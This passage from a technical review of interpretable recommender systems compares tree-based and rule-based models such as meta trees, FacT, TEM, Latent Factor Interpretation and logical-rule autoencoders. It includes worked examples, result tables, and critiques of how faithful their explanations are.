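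Shulman and Wolf do not report how many users had reverse trees or negative correlations, and they give no significance tests, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is. If only a dozen users had clearly negative correlations, a few of them could account for the whole difference.

The paper also doesn't specify which ratings the correlations are based on. If they are based only on the ratings the models learned from, the hidden ratings are a fair test of whether the reversal continues. If they also include the hidden ratings, the negative group would contain some people whose hidden ratings just happened to run against the averages. Selecting people this way would make SVD++ look bad on them, and a model that relied less on the averages look better, even if nobody was a lasting contrarian.

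When a user has few ratings, their correlation with the averages can easily be negative by chance. If the true correlation is 0.3, a sample of 16 ratings will show a negative one about 13% of the time, and a sample of 100 about once in a thousand times. The negative group therefore probably includes many users who have few ratings but not unusual tastes. Having few ratings is unlikely to explain the trees' advantage on its own, though, because the trees and SVD++ performed similarly at every number of ratings.

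Shulman and Wolf also removed random ratings from users' records on MovieLens 100K and rebuilt the trees. The meta trees kept the same tests far more often than trees grown from one user's ratings alone. This does not settle whether the reversals are stable, because the comparison did not include leaf values. A reverse tree has much the same tests as a classic tree and differs in its leaf values, so a tree could switch from one type to the other and still count as unchanged.

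### What earlier researchers knew

Shulman and Wolf write that, to their knowledge, the phenomenon was unknown. Collaborative filters had in fact been able to use opposite tastes since the 1990s. In the correlation method that Breese and colleagues tested, the predicted vote of user $a$ on item $j$ is

$$p_{a,j} = \bar v_a + \frac{\sum_i w(a,i)\,(v_{i,j} - \bar v_i)}{\sum_i |w(a,i)|}$$

Here $\bar v_a$ is the user's average vote, $v_{i,j}$ is another user's vote on the item, and $w(a,i)$ is the correlation between the two users, which can be negative. Suppose a contrarian has an average of 3.0 and correlations of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 with three people who rated a film 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 stars above their own averages. The weighted sum is −0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −1.6, and dividing by 1.5, the sum of the absolute correlations, gives −1.07. The contrarian's predicted rating is therefore about 1.9, although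 all three people liked the film. This formula has no fixed item bias to cancel.

Whether negative correlations help in practice was long an open question. In *Social Information Filtering*, Shardanand and Maes (1995) tested several methods on the ratings of 1,000 users of Ringo, a music recommender. One method used negative correlations. Another, which measured agreement from the midpoint of the rating scale, left them out because very negative values were too rare to make much difference. Strong contrarians must therefore have been rare on Ringo, since anyone who consistently opposed the general opinion would have correlated negatively with most other users.

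Herlocker and colleagues ran versions with and without negative correlations but did not report how much difference this made. They also found that two users who had rated only three to five of the same films often had a very high correlation, yet were frequently terrible predictors for each other. When two users shared fewer than 50 films, they therefore multiplied the correlation by $n/50$, where $n$ is the number of shared films. A correlation of −0.8 based on five films then counts as −0.08. This protects the system from chance disagreements but also makes a real contrarian harder to recognise early on.

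Herlocker and colleagues recommended basing each prediction on roughly the 20 to 60 most similar users, which in a large system would usually leave out people with opposite tastes. They also remarked that a user who disagrees with the majority provides a lot of information, and suggested that this was why giving more weight to films that divide opinion had not improved their predictions.

Later work did not settle the matter. A review, *Recommender Systems* (2012), cites a paper by Zeng, Shang and colleagues on whether dissimilar users can contribute to accuracy and diversity. The survey *Trust your neighbors* (2021) describes negative correlations as generally less reliable than positive ones. It reports that using them brought no significant gain in accuracy in some experiments but seems to help in certain settings.

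Researchers also knew that collaborative filtering served some people badly. Claypool, Gokhale and colleagues called them "grey sheep" in a 1999 workshop paper, *Combining Content-Based and Collaborative Filters in an Online Newspaper*. Grey sheep don't consistently agree or disagree with any group, so other people's ratings do little to predict theirs. One remedy is to rely more on the content of the items.

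Contrarians are a different case because their disagreement is consistent. If a model can reverse the relationship, average ratings are as useful for predicting the ratings of a user whose correlation with them is −0.6 as for one whose correlation is 0.6. A system that treated every badly served user as a grey sheep would miss this predictable pattern.

The closest precedent comes from the Netflix contest. In one of the models that Koren and Bell describe, each user has a number that multiplies the item bias. Leaving out the parts that change over time, the baseline becomes

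$$b_{ui} = \mu + b_u + c_u\, b_i$$

An ordinary user has a $c_u$ of about 1, and someone who reacts half as strongly to a film's general merit has a $c_u$ of 0.5. With a $c_u$ of −1, the model predicts 2.5 for film A and 4.5 for film B, which match the contrarian's ratings in the example, so the formula can represent a contrarian without the latent factors. Koren and Bell introduced this multiplier because people use the rating scale differently. A penalty pulls it toward 1, so a user needs a fair number of ratings before it can become negative.

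The version of SVD++ that Shulman and Wolf used, from the standard software package Surprise, has no such multiplier. Their test therefore found a weakness in one popular model that other unreadable models may not share. It also didn't isolate the cause, because they did not try adding $c_u$ to SVD++. If the fixed item bias is the cause, this change should remove much of the trees' advantage among contrarians. If the advantage remained, something else would have to explain it, perhaps what the networks had learned from other users with similar records.

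Their claim of novelty is therefore too broad if it refers to people with opposite tastes, because correlation methods could already handle them in 1995. The narrower finding, that SVD++ does worse than meta trees for people whose ratings run against the averages, may well have been new.

### Why someone's ratings might run backwards

Shulman and Wolf describe users with reverse trees as people who prefer "bad" films or jokes. Some people do enjoy films that most viewers consider terrible, and a few may enjoy jokes that offend most people, but several other kinds of user would have the same tree.

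One possible explanation is selection, which can also make someone look like a lover of old films. A person who sees popular films only when friends insist, and obscure films only after reading a lot about them, may rate the popular ones low and the obscure ones high. The tree would then predict a high rating for every film with a low average, including hundreds the user would not enjoy. Shulman and Wolf also found reverse trees on Jester, where this kind of selection is a less likely explanation because the site chooses which jokes to show.

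Alternatively, the user may have misread the scale and thought 1 was the best mark. Herlocker and colleagues attribute differences in ratings to differences in how people perceive both the world and the scale. The usual corrections do not fix a reversed scale. Subtracting the user's average only removes a tendency to rate high or low, and dividing by the standard deviation only removes a tendency to use extreme marks.

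A contrarian user's average rating can help show whether they reversed the scale or prefer unpopular films. The mean rating on MovieLens 100K is about 3.5, partly because people mostly watch films they expect to like. Someone who behaved like everyone else but reversed the scale would average about 2.5, while someone who preferred unpopular films, and mostly watched those, should average closer to 3.5. Some scales are also harder to misread than others. Ringo's and Jester's would both be difficult to reverse by mistake, because Ringo labelled each of its seven points, from "Pass the earplugs" at 1 to "BOOM! One of my FAVORITE few!" at 7, and Jester's scale runs from negative to positive numbers.

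Fake profiles are a less likely cause. People plant them to raise or lower the predictions for particular items, and a fake profile has most influence if it resembles many real users. Common strategies therefore rate other items close to their averages, or give top marks to very popular items, which would make the profile look like an average-follower. Profiles with random ratings would have correlations near zero, some of them negative by chance. Real users can also distort their own records, and Hawat and colleagues describe people who do this deliberately to confuse the system.

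Treating unusual ratings as noise can prevent a recommender from identifying a contrarian. Hawat and colleagues review filters that remove or correct ratings that don't seem to reflect a user's true preferences. In one example, a user who usually gives high ratings gives an unusually low score to an action film that was expected to succeed, and the filter marks the rating as noise. Ratings like this are the main evidence of a contrarian's taste. Deleting them before training would make the user look more conventional, and the reverse tree might never appear. Hawat and colleagues also warn that not every outlier is harmful.

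The cause of a reversal hardly matters for predicting ratings. A user who has misread the scale will probably give the next popular film a 1, and a reverse tree will correctly predict a low rating. The cause does matter for recommendations, because a recommender shows people the items with the highest predictions. A reverse tree would produce a good list for someone who loves unpopular films, but someone who has misread the scale would get films they are likely to hate, even though the tree's RMSE on their hidden ratings could be just as low. The system could tell these users apart by asking whether they enjoyed one of the popular films they rated 1.

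## Trees combined with latent factors

A hard meta tree contains its whole prediction, but a tree combined with latent factors accounts for only part of the model's prediction, and how much a reader learns depends on which part. In functional matrix factorization, the tree picks the new user's vector, and the film vectors remain unexplained. Factorization trees (FacT) use a second tree to pick the item's vector as well. Tree-enhanced embedding (TEM) adds a score based on tree rules to a score based on latent vectors. In Latent Factor Interpretation, the trees imitate the item vectors of a finished model and play no part in its recommendations.

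### FacT: a tree for users and a tree for items

Tao, Jia and colleagues, who introduced FacT in *The FacT*, took their node features from written reviews. They used sentiment analysis to find the features that reviewers mention, such as a restaurant's burgers or its cleanliness, and to mark each mention as positive or negative. The user tree and the item tree combine these marks differently:

$$F^{\text{user}} = p + n, \qquad F^{\text{item}} = p - n$$

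For a user, $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of positive and negative mentions of the feature in that user's reviews. For an item, they are the same counts across all reviews of it. If the feature is never mentioned, the value is "unknown" instead of zero. A restaurant with five compliments and five complaints about its cleanliness therefore has a value of 0, while one whose cleanliness nobody mentions goes down a separate branch.

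The trees and vectors together minimise a loss with two main parts:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \left(r_{ij} - u_i^\top v_j\right)^2 \;-\; \lambda_b \sum_{i} \sum_{(j,k)} \log \sigma\!\left(u_i^\top v_j - u_i^\top v_k\right)$$

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the predicted ratings, where $u_i$ is the user's vector and $v_j$ is the item's. The second part measures how well the predictions order pairs of items where the user rated $j$ above $k$, or rated $j$ but not $k$. If the model predicts 4.0 for $j$ and 3.0 for $k$, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss (before weighting by $\lambda_b$). If the predictions are swapped, it adds 1.31. The loss also includes the usual penalty on large values.

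FacT chooses its tests much as functional matrix factorization chooses its questions, but it tries each feature with each possible threshold. A test divides the users into those at or above the threshold, those below it and those who never mention the feature.

FacT also alternates between trees and vectors, but it grows one tree for users and another for items. It starts with item vectors from ordinary matrix factorization, uses them to grow the user tree, and then uses the vectors at that tree's leaves to grow the item tree. It keeps regrowing the two trees in turn until the loss hardly changes between rounds.

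Each node's vector is its parent's vector plus a correction, so a user's vector becomes more specific further down the tree. Tao and colleagues add one more correction after the leaf, individual to each user and item. For example, if the people at a leaf share the vector (1.1, −0.1) and a restaurant has the vector (3.0, 2.0), the shared prediction is 3.3 − 0.2 = 3.1 stars. An individual correction of (−0.1, 0.4) changes one person's vector to (1.0, 0.3) and their prediction to 3.6 stars.

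No test in the tree explains the extra half star. Tao and colleagues argue that their explanations are guaranteed to be faithful because the latent vectors are a function of the rules. The rules determine the vector that everyone at a leaf shares, but not the individual corrections.

### Accuracy on Amazon and Yelp

The researchers tested FacT on Amazon reviews of phones and accessories (6,285 users and 12,626 products) and on Yelp reviews of restaurants (10,719 users and 10,410 restaurants). Before filtering, 73% of the Amazon users had written only one review, so the researchers removed users and products with too few reviews. About 100 features remained in each dataset. The trees had six levels and the vectors had 20 factors.

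They scored the ranked lists with NDCG, which gives a relevant item less credit the further down the list it appears. In the usual version, an item in first place counts fully and one in third place counts half. A perfect list scores 1. These are the scores for the top ten places:

| Method | Learns from | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | Counts | 0.0961 | 0.1060 |
| Functional matrix factorization | Ratings | 0.1009 | 0.0931 |
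| Matrix factorization trained to rank | Ratings | 0.1185 | 0.1266 |
| EFM | Ratings and reviews | 0.1109 | 0.1071 |
| MTER | Ratings and reviews | 0.1351 | 0.1380 |
| FacT | Ratings and reviews | 0.1482 | 0.1499 |

EFM and MTER represent users, items and review features with a shared set of latent vectors, then explain a recommendation by finding the features most closely related to it. FacT scored 9.7% higher than MTER on Amazon and 8.6% higher on Yelp. It scored 25% and 18% higher than matrix factorization trained to rank, but that method did not use the reviews, so MTER is the fairer comparison.

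Functional matrix factorization did worse than a popularity list on Yelp. It minimises the error of predicted ratings, but a method can predict ratings fairly well and still put the wrong items at the top. The lowest-scoring method in the study, a non-negative form of matrix factorization that scored 0.0649 and 0.0564, also minimises rating error.

Tao and colleagues tested the inherited vectors by turning off inheritance from parent nodes in six-level trees. NDCG for the top 50 places fell from 0.2367 to 0.1892 on Amazon and from 0.2477 to 0.1985 on Yelp, while a popularity list scored 0.1886 and 0.1944. Without inheritance, then, sorting people and products by what reviews mention was barely better than ranking by popularity. If a six-level tree had all 729 possible leaves, each would hold about nine Amazon users, too few to learn 20 numbers from scratch.

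The article does not make clear whether the reduced version kept the individual corrections. It also gives no scores for a version that lacks only those corrections. Such scores would show how much of FacT's accuracy comes from the part that a reader can trace.

The test on new users comes closer to this, because a new user has no individual correction yet. The researchers trained the model on 95% of the users and treated the rest as new. They counted the features in each new user's first zero to five reviews, used those counts to follow the user tree to a leaf, and ranked the items with that leaf's vector. FacT did better than functional matrix factorization throughout, and its lead grew with the number of reviews.

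FacT has two advantages in this comparison. It uses reviews, which contain much more information than the star ratings that functional matrix factorization uses, and it trains for ranking, which is what the test measures. Tao and colleagues attribute part of the lead to the ranking loss and the item tree, neither of which depends on what the newcomer wrote.

### Asking people about the explanations

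Tao and colleagues also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They could not see what these people had bought, so each participant read the reviews of a randomly selected person from the dataset, inferred that person's tastes, and judged the recommendations from that person's point of view. The researchers collected 300 questionnaires. The average scores, from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive), were:

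| Question | Data | EFM | MTER | FacT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the recommendations? | Amazon | 3.64 | 3.96 | 4.45 |
| | Yelp | 3.45 | 4.06 | 4.30 |
| Do the explanations match your preference? | Amazon | 3.48 | 3.88 | 4.03 |
| | Yelp | 3.40 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Any idea how we make recommendations? | Amazon | 3.07 | 3.02 | 3.88 |
| | Yelp | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.94 |

FacT's lead was statistically significant for the first and third questions but not for the second, which was about whether the explanations were right. The largest gain was on the third question, which measured only whether participants said they had an idea of how the system worked, not whether that idea was correct.

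In a second study, participants took two interviews in random order. FacT asked how they liked a feature, and functional matrix factorization asked how they liked an item. They then voted for the better system:

| Question | Amazon: FacT to rival | Yelp: FacT to rival |
|---|---|---|
| Better recommendations | 63 to 44 | 64 to 40 |
| Explanations that help you understand | 64 to 43 | 70 to 34 |
| Explanations that help you decide | 62 to 45 | 71 to 33 |

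The votes are better evidence than the questionnaires because these participants judged recommendations made for them. The preference for FacT is clear for restaurants but weaker for phones and accessories. Tao and colleagues mark the first two results there as significant, but 63 to 44 would just miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. People may find it easier to say how they feel about burgers than about a restaurant they have never visited.

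### What a burger node measures

The example tree in the article has a node for "burger". Tao and colleagues describe users who reach the same branch as having expressed a preference for burgers, and their sample explanation tells the user that a restaurant "matches your preference on burger". The formula for users adds compliments and complaints together, however. With an invented threshold of 4, four reviewers would go to these branches:

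| Reviewer | Compliments about burgers | Complaints about burgers | Value | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 0 | 6 | At or above 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 6 | At or above 4 |
| Carla | 2 | 0 | 2 | Below 4 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

Ann and Ben share a branch, while Carla, who has only praised burgers, is on a different one. The system normalises the counts and sorts them into ranges before using them. This changes the thresholds, but the counts still combine praise with complaints.

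The test may still be a good one. Someone who has complained about six burgers has probably ordered at least six, and may care more about burgers than most people do, so Ben and Ann could well want the same restaurants. But the node measures how much someone writes about burgers. A reader who takes it as a measure of liking will misunderstand Ben, who might have hated every burger his friends made him try.

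Tao and colleagues correctly describe the count as the relative emphasis a user gives to a feature, but the wording of their explanation templates is inaccurate. One template offers a choice between "emphasize" and "taste", and another between "preference" and "choice". Only "emphasize" fits the formula. *Explainable Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) uses a similar count but calls it "attention", which is more accurate, and defines it as how much the user cares about the feature. On a scale from 1 to 5, one mention gives an attention of about 2.85 and six mentions give almost 5, whether the mentions are compliments or complaints.

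The same problem affects the interview for new users. The tree sorted people in the training data by how often they mentioned burgers, but the interview asks how much they like them. The article does not specify which answer leads to which branch. If "I like them" leads to the upper branch, the newcomer joins Ann and Ben. A newcomer who dislikes burgers has no obvious branch to follow, because none stands for dislike.

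The system can say that a restaurant "matches" a user's interest in burgers if "burger" appears on both the user's path and the restaurant's path. But the model never compares the user's interest in burgers with the quality of the restaurant's burgers. It multiplies the user's vector by the restaurant's vector, and the score could be high mainly because of other tests on the two paths or because of the individual corrections. To find out whether burgers raised the score, someone would have to move the restaurant to another burger branch and recalculate the prediction.

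A reader of FacT can therefore learn which tests placed a user in one group and a restaurant in another, but why the two groups suit each other depends on the 20 unnamed numbers in each vector. Still, FacT's explanations have a definite connection to the model, which many other explanations lack. *FIRE* (2025) describes systems that generate review-style explanations, such as "this is a great movie", and finds that such fluent text often fails to reflect the reasons for the recommendation.

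Another advantage of FacT is that anyone can check its node labels against a formula. *Hierarchical Matrix Factorization for Interpretable Collaborative Filtering* (Sugahara and Okamoto, 2023) builds a hierarchy from ratings alone, with no tests at its nodes. Each user or film is a weighted mixture of groups, and readers have to infer what a group means from its members. The strongest members of one film group are *Pulp Fiction* and three *Star Wars* films. Sugahara and Okamoto suggest that men may prefer this group, because the user groups with the highest scores for it are mostly men. But seven of the nine people listed for the user group with the lowest score are also men. Because the label isn't based on a formula, it is hard to say what evidence would show it to be wrong.

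Their method had a lower RMSE than ordinary matrix factorization on MovieLens 100K (1.066 versus 1.113) and a slightly higher one on MovieLens 1M (0.920 versus 0.913). They trained on older ratings and tested on newer ones, which is harder than predicting ratings hidden at random.

### TEM: rules for one part of the score

FacT uses its trees to choose both vectors in the prediction, whereas *TEM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2018) keeps a separate latent vector for each user and item and uses trees only to supply an additional term. TEM predicts whether a user will visit a place, using attributes such as the user's age, country and travel style and the place's tags and price. Its data came from TripAdvisor and covered visits to London attractions and New York restaurants.

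TEM first grows up to 500 trees by boosting, a method in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Every combination of a user and a place reaches one leaf in each tree. The path to a leaf is a rule that combines several attributes, for example that the user is under 18 and not from France and the restaurant is French. Ordinary boosting adds up the numbers at these leaves to make a prediction, but TEM discards those numbers and learns a vector for each rule.

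The final score is a sum:

$$\hat y = b_0 + \sum_t b_t x_t + r_1^\top (p_u \odot q_i) + r_2^\top e(u,i)$$

The first two terms are a constant and a separate effect for each attribute. The third combines the latent vectors of the user and the place by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate, much as in matrix factorization. The fourth uses $e(u,i)$, a weighted combination of the rule vectors. A small neural network called an attention network sets the weights for each pair of user and place. The user is shown the rules with the highest weights as the explanation.

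Wang and colleagues call the whole prediction process fully transparent. Shulman and Wolf object that the explanations cover only part of the score, and the equation supports their objection. For example, if the constant and the separate attributes contribute −0.5, the latent vectors 2.0 and the rules 0.5, the total of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Without the rules, the probability would be 0.82, and without the latent vectors it would be 0.50. The explanation would list the rules, although the latent vectors raised the probability far more. Wang and colleagues show how much individual rules contributed for one user, but not how those contributions compare with that of the latent vectors.

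The unnamed latent factors also affect which rules get a high weight, because the attention network takes $p_u \odot q_i$ as an input. Two people with identical attributes can therefore receive different explanations for the same place. Wang and colleagues intended this, because such people may choose the same place for different reasons. But a reader can't tell from the rules why the two people's weights differ.

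A rule with a high attention weight can also lower the recommendation score. In the version of TEM that averages the rules, a rule's contribution is proportional to its weight times $r_2^\top v$, where $v$ is the rule's vector, and $r_2^\top v$ can be negative. Suppose rule A has a weight of 0.6 and an $r_2^\top v$ of −0.5, and rule B has a weight of 0.3 and an $r_2^\top v$ of 1.2. Rule A lowers the score by 0.30 and rule B raises it by 0.36, but an explanation that ranks rules by attention would give rule A as the main reason for recommending the place.

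Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Explainable Recommendation* (2018), a survey that Zhang and Chen later updated, describes the dispute. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what one means by an explanation. The dispute does not have to be settled for the averaging version of TEM, because each rule's actual contribution is easy to calculate. Wang and colleagues calculated the contributions for five attractions and five rules and found that they generally agreed with the attention weights. The system could rank the rules by contribution instead.

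### Reading TEM's rules

In the article's worked example, the system recommends the viewing platform of the Shard, a skyscraper, to a London woman aged 35 to 49 who likes art, architecture and quiet places. The rule with the highest weight applies to women who seek peace and quiet and are not aged 25 to 34, and links them to landmarks tagged "Walk Around". Another rule applies to anyone who is neither aged 50 to 64 nor from the United States, and links them to places tagged "Top Deck & Canary Wharf".

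The second rule applies to a large share of people, so we learn almost nothing about this woman from it. A condition such as "not aged 50 to 64" arises when a tree splits off one age group and the person is not in it. Wang and colleagues interpret the rules as evidence of her special interest in the three tags involved. They support this by checking that the tags occur often in her past visits, which is more persuasive than the rules themselves.

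They also tried changing the recommendations by hand. For a simulated user who wanted gardens suitable for nature lovers, they raised the weights of the rules that contain both attributes. Three new places entered the top five: the Greenwich Foot Tunnel, which runs under the Thames; Covent Garden, a district of shops and theatres; and Kensington Gardens, the only garden of the three. The adjustment changed the list without retraining the model, as promised, but the result would have surprised a user who trusted the word "garden" in a rule.

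### TEM's results, and a failed attempt to repeat them

To test TEM, Wang and colleagues mixed each place a user had visited with 50 places the user had not visited, and had each method score all 51. They measured NDCG for the top five and log loss, which rises when a method gives a low probability to what happened, so lower is better.

| Method | London log loss | London NDCG | New York log loss | New York NDCG |
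|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone | 0.1251 | 0.6785 | 0.1916 | 0.3943 |
| Neural factorization machine | 0.0892 | 0.6812 | 0.1471 | 0.4020 |
| TEM, averaging the rules | 0.0818 | 0.6821 | 0.1235 | 0.4019 |
| TEM, taking the maximum | 0.0791 | 0.6828 | 0.1192 | 0.4038 |

The neural factorization machine is an opaque model that learns combinations of attributes without showing which ones. The better version of TEM predicted probabilities more accurately, with log loss 11% lower than this model's in London and 19% lower in New York. Its ranking scores were nearly the same, so users would see lists of about equal quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that TEM's rules cover only combinations present in the training data, which limits its ability to rank new ones.

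The more accurate version is also harder to explain because it sets each coordinate of $e(u,i)$ to the largest value among the weighted rule vectors. A rule with a high weight may contribute nothing if its value is below the largest in every coordinate. The case study of the London woman used the averaging version.

Shulman and Wolf implemented TEM for their own comparison but could not get reasonable results despite considerable effort. They suspected that the method needs many attributes. The TripAdvisor data had 3,230 attribute values for users and 4,731 for attractions, whereas their film data had little more than genres, a year and two summaries of the ratings. The tasks also differed, since TEM had predicted visits and they needed to predict ratings. They published no scores for TEM, so readers can't tell how poor the results were or whether the data, the task or their implementation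 caused them.

### Latent Factor Interpretation: trees that imitate a finished model

FacT and TEM both build trees into the recommender. In *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017) instead used trees to explain a recommender after training it. They trained ordinary matrix factorization on MovieLens 20M and collected descriptions of the films from IMDB and TV Tropes, a site that catalogues storytelling conventions. For each latent factor, they then trained a decision tree to predict a film's value on that factor from its description.

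Putting these trees together with the original user vectors gives what Datta and colleagues call a shadow model:

$$\tilde r_u(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_{uj}\, f_j(a)$$

Here $a$ is the film's description, $f_j$ is the tree for factor $j$, and $u_{uj}$ is the user's value for that factor. The shadow model is a stand-in that predicts ratings from genres, keywords and other readable attributes. The original model still makes the recommendations.

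A shadow model can predict the same ratings as the original even when its latent factors are wrong, so the researchers compared the two models' predicted ratings and also compared the trees' predictions with the original latent factors. In an invented example, a film's original vector is (2.0, 1.0), and the trees predict (1.7, 1.9). For a user with the vector (1.5, 0.5), both models predict 3.5 stars because the errors on the two factors cancel, so comparing ratings for this user alone would miss them. For a user with the vector (0.5, 2.0), the original predicts 3.0 stars and the shadow model predicts 4.65.

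Linear formulas did worse than trees on both measures, and the gap was wider for ratings than for factors. Datta and colleagues suspect that the linear formulas had a consistent bias that added up when the model combined many factors. The best shadow model on both measures imitated 50 factors with trees of up to five levels. Among the other shadow models, different settings gave the closest ratings and the closest factors.

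Fifty trees with up to 32 leaves each are too much to read, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the shadow model is more complex than the model it explains. They therefore also measure the influence of each attribute by replacing the film's value for it with one drawn at random from all films, keeping the other attributes fixed, and averaging the change in the predicted rating. Suppose the shadow model predicts 4.2 stars for a science-fiction film and 3.7 without that label, and 10% of films have the label. The average prediction after random replacement is 0.1 × 4.2 + 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.75, so the label's influence is 4.2 − 3.75 = 0.45 stars.

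The user sees a list of influences, such as the ten largest for *Inspector Gadget*. This list is two steps removed from the recommendation, since it only summarises the shadow model, which only approximates the original. The random replacement can also create films that don't exist, such as one that loses its science-fiction label but keeps its keywords about space travel. The trees used in this explanation are hidden from the user, so their readability doesn't directly help the user.

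### A test with known preferences

Datta and colleagues had no user study. Instead, they simulated people whose tastes they knew. They wrote preference profiles in terms of film attributes, assigned them to simulated users, generated ratings, trained matrix factorization on those ratings, and checked whether the explanations recovered the attributes they had started from. A score of 1 means close agreement. For comparison, they scored the same explanations against partly randomised and fully random profiles:

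| Profiles | Latent factors | True profile | Partly random | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0 |

The explanations always fit the true profile better than a random one. With three profiles, they also fit it much better than a partly random one. With ten profiles, that second difference was only 0.03, which was not significant in a sample of 20 but was in a larger one. An explanation that fits someone's real tastes barely better than a partly random version of them would be of little use.

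The explanation method may not be the cause of the low scores. If a recommender has learned the wrong preferences, an accurate explanation should describe those wrong preferences, and this test would mark it as wrong. Three latent factors are few for representing eight different profiles, and with eight factors the score rose from 0.26 to 0.40. Datta and colleagues also built a factor model by hand that encoded the simulated preferences directly. Their method recovered the preferences perfectly from this model, so at least some of the errors in the main test arose when matrix factorization learned from the ratings.

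The method depends on outside descriptions of the films, so it cannot explain a factor that no recorded attribute can predict. More recent work uses sparse autoencoders to look for nameable concepts in the latent vectors themselves, as in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026).

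## Readable recommenders without trees

Some weaknesses of tree recommenders, such as the shortage of data at the leaves, come from branching, while others, such as overstated labels and numbers that nobody can explain, could affect any readable model. Three designs without trees help to separate the two kinds. One uses logical rules, one describes each viewer with a few yes-or-no bits, and one extracts features from an opaque recommender.

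### Rules instead of paths

In *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations*, Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026) built a recommender from rules about which items a person has interacted with. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, in this case a user's list of items. The recommender suggests items that it scores highly but are not on the list.

Each rule has a weight between −1 and 1 for every item. A weight above 0.5 means that the rule requires the item to be on the user's list, and a weight below −0.5 means that it requires the item to be absent. Any weight in between leaves the item out of the rule. One more number, the gate, determines whether AND or OR joins the conditions. The score of item $j$ for user $u$ is then

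$$s_{uj} = b_j + \sum_{k\,:\,r_k(u)=1} W_{jk}$$

Here $b_j$ is a constant for the item, $r_k(u)$ is 1 if rule $k$ holds for the user and 0 otherwise, and $W_{jk}$ is the amount the rule adds to the item's score.

The article prints two rules that led the system to recommend *The Green Mile* to a MovieLens user who had watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*:

| Rule | Adds to the score |
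|---|---|
| *Shawshank* AND *Schindler's List* AND *Forrest Gump* | 0.87 |
| *Shawshank* OR *The Godfather* OR *Schindler's List* OR *Goodfellas* | 0.72 |

Both rules hold for this user, so together they add 1.59. Without *Forrest Gump*, only the second rule would hold and the total would be 0.72. Someone who had watched only *Goodfellas* would also get 0.72 from these two rules.

A path through a tree is always an AND rule, because a case has to meet every condition on it. To express the OR rule above, a tree would have to test the four films one after another and repeat the same value at four of its five leaves. A tree also places each person at a single leaf, while many rules can hold for the same person. A missing vote can do less harm here than in the item trees of 1998, because any one of the films in an OR rule is enough and their order doesn't matter.

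The choice between AND and OR affected accuracy, which fell by 12.5% on MovieLens 100K, 16.7% on MovieLens 1M and 40.9% on Yelp when Pan and colleagues fixed half the rules as AND and half as OR. Yelp has the emptiest table of the three, and few people there will have visited the same three restaurants, so AND rules may rarely hold. The experiment did not include trees, but it suggests that a model restricted to AND could lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to readability.

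Like MotherTree, the system makes hard decisions throughout training and so avoids the loss that occurs when meta trees' soft tests become hard ones.

Negation is harder to interpret. In the article's diagram, one rule adds 0.82 to an item's score if the user has watched item 5, 23 or 47, or has not watched item 12. On MovieLens 1M, the average film has ratings from fewer than 5% of users, so if item 12 were an average film, the rule would hold for more than 95% of them. Knowing that it held would reveal almost nothing about a user. In practice, the rule would withhold 0.82 from the few who had watched item 12 and none of the other three. Pan and colleagues remove rules that hold for everybody or nobody, but keep those that hold for nearly everybody.

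The rules printed in the article have two to four conditions each, but the article reports neither the average length nor how many rules typically hold for one user. Accuracy on MovieLens 1M was highest with 2,000 rules. With a weight in each rule for each of the 3,706 films, that makes about 7.4 million weights, though Pan and colleagues call a set of this size concise. A reader can check any single recommendation by adding up the film's weights from the rules that hold for the user, but understanding the whole model would be at least as hard as reading hundreds of item trees.

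Pan and colleagues compared the rules with three opaque methods by NDCG for the top 20 places:

| Method | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 0.3484 | 0.3058 | 0.0747 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.3394 | 0.3102 | 0.0951 |
| MultVAE | 0.3532 | 0.3227 | 0.0953 |
| Logical rules | 0.3578 | 0.3263 | 0.0982 |

The rules scored between 1% and 3% higher than MultVAE, a probabilistic autoencoder from 2018. The article reports no significance tests, and stronger models exist. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) measured an NDCG of 0.293 for ELSA, a newer autoencoder, and 0.242 for MultVAE on a large song dataset in *From Knots to Knobs*. They tuned MultVAE only lightly and estimated that this lowered its score by about 5%, which is much less than the gap between the two models.

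### A viewer in a few bits

The rules describe a user by a list of films. Deyo and Elser (2023), in *A transparent approach to data representation*, used a much shorter description. Each Netflix viewer gets a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, and each film gets one weight per bit. The predicted rating is

$$\hat r_{vm} = \bar r_m + a_v + \sum_{k=1}^{d} b_{vk}\,w_{mk}$$

The film's average rating $\bar r_m$ and the viewer's bias $a_v$ form the baseline. The viewer's $k$th bit is $b_{vk}$, and $w_{mk}$ is the film's weight for that bit.

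In one model with eight bits, *Miss Congeniality* has a weight of 0.58 for the first bit and 0.81 for the second. Suppose the film's average is 3.4 stars, a viewer tends to rate 0.2 below average, and only the viewer's first two bits are 1. The prediction is 3.4 − 0.2 + 0.58 + 0.81 = 4.59 stars. If the second bit were 0, the prediction would be 3.78 stars.

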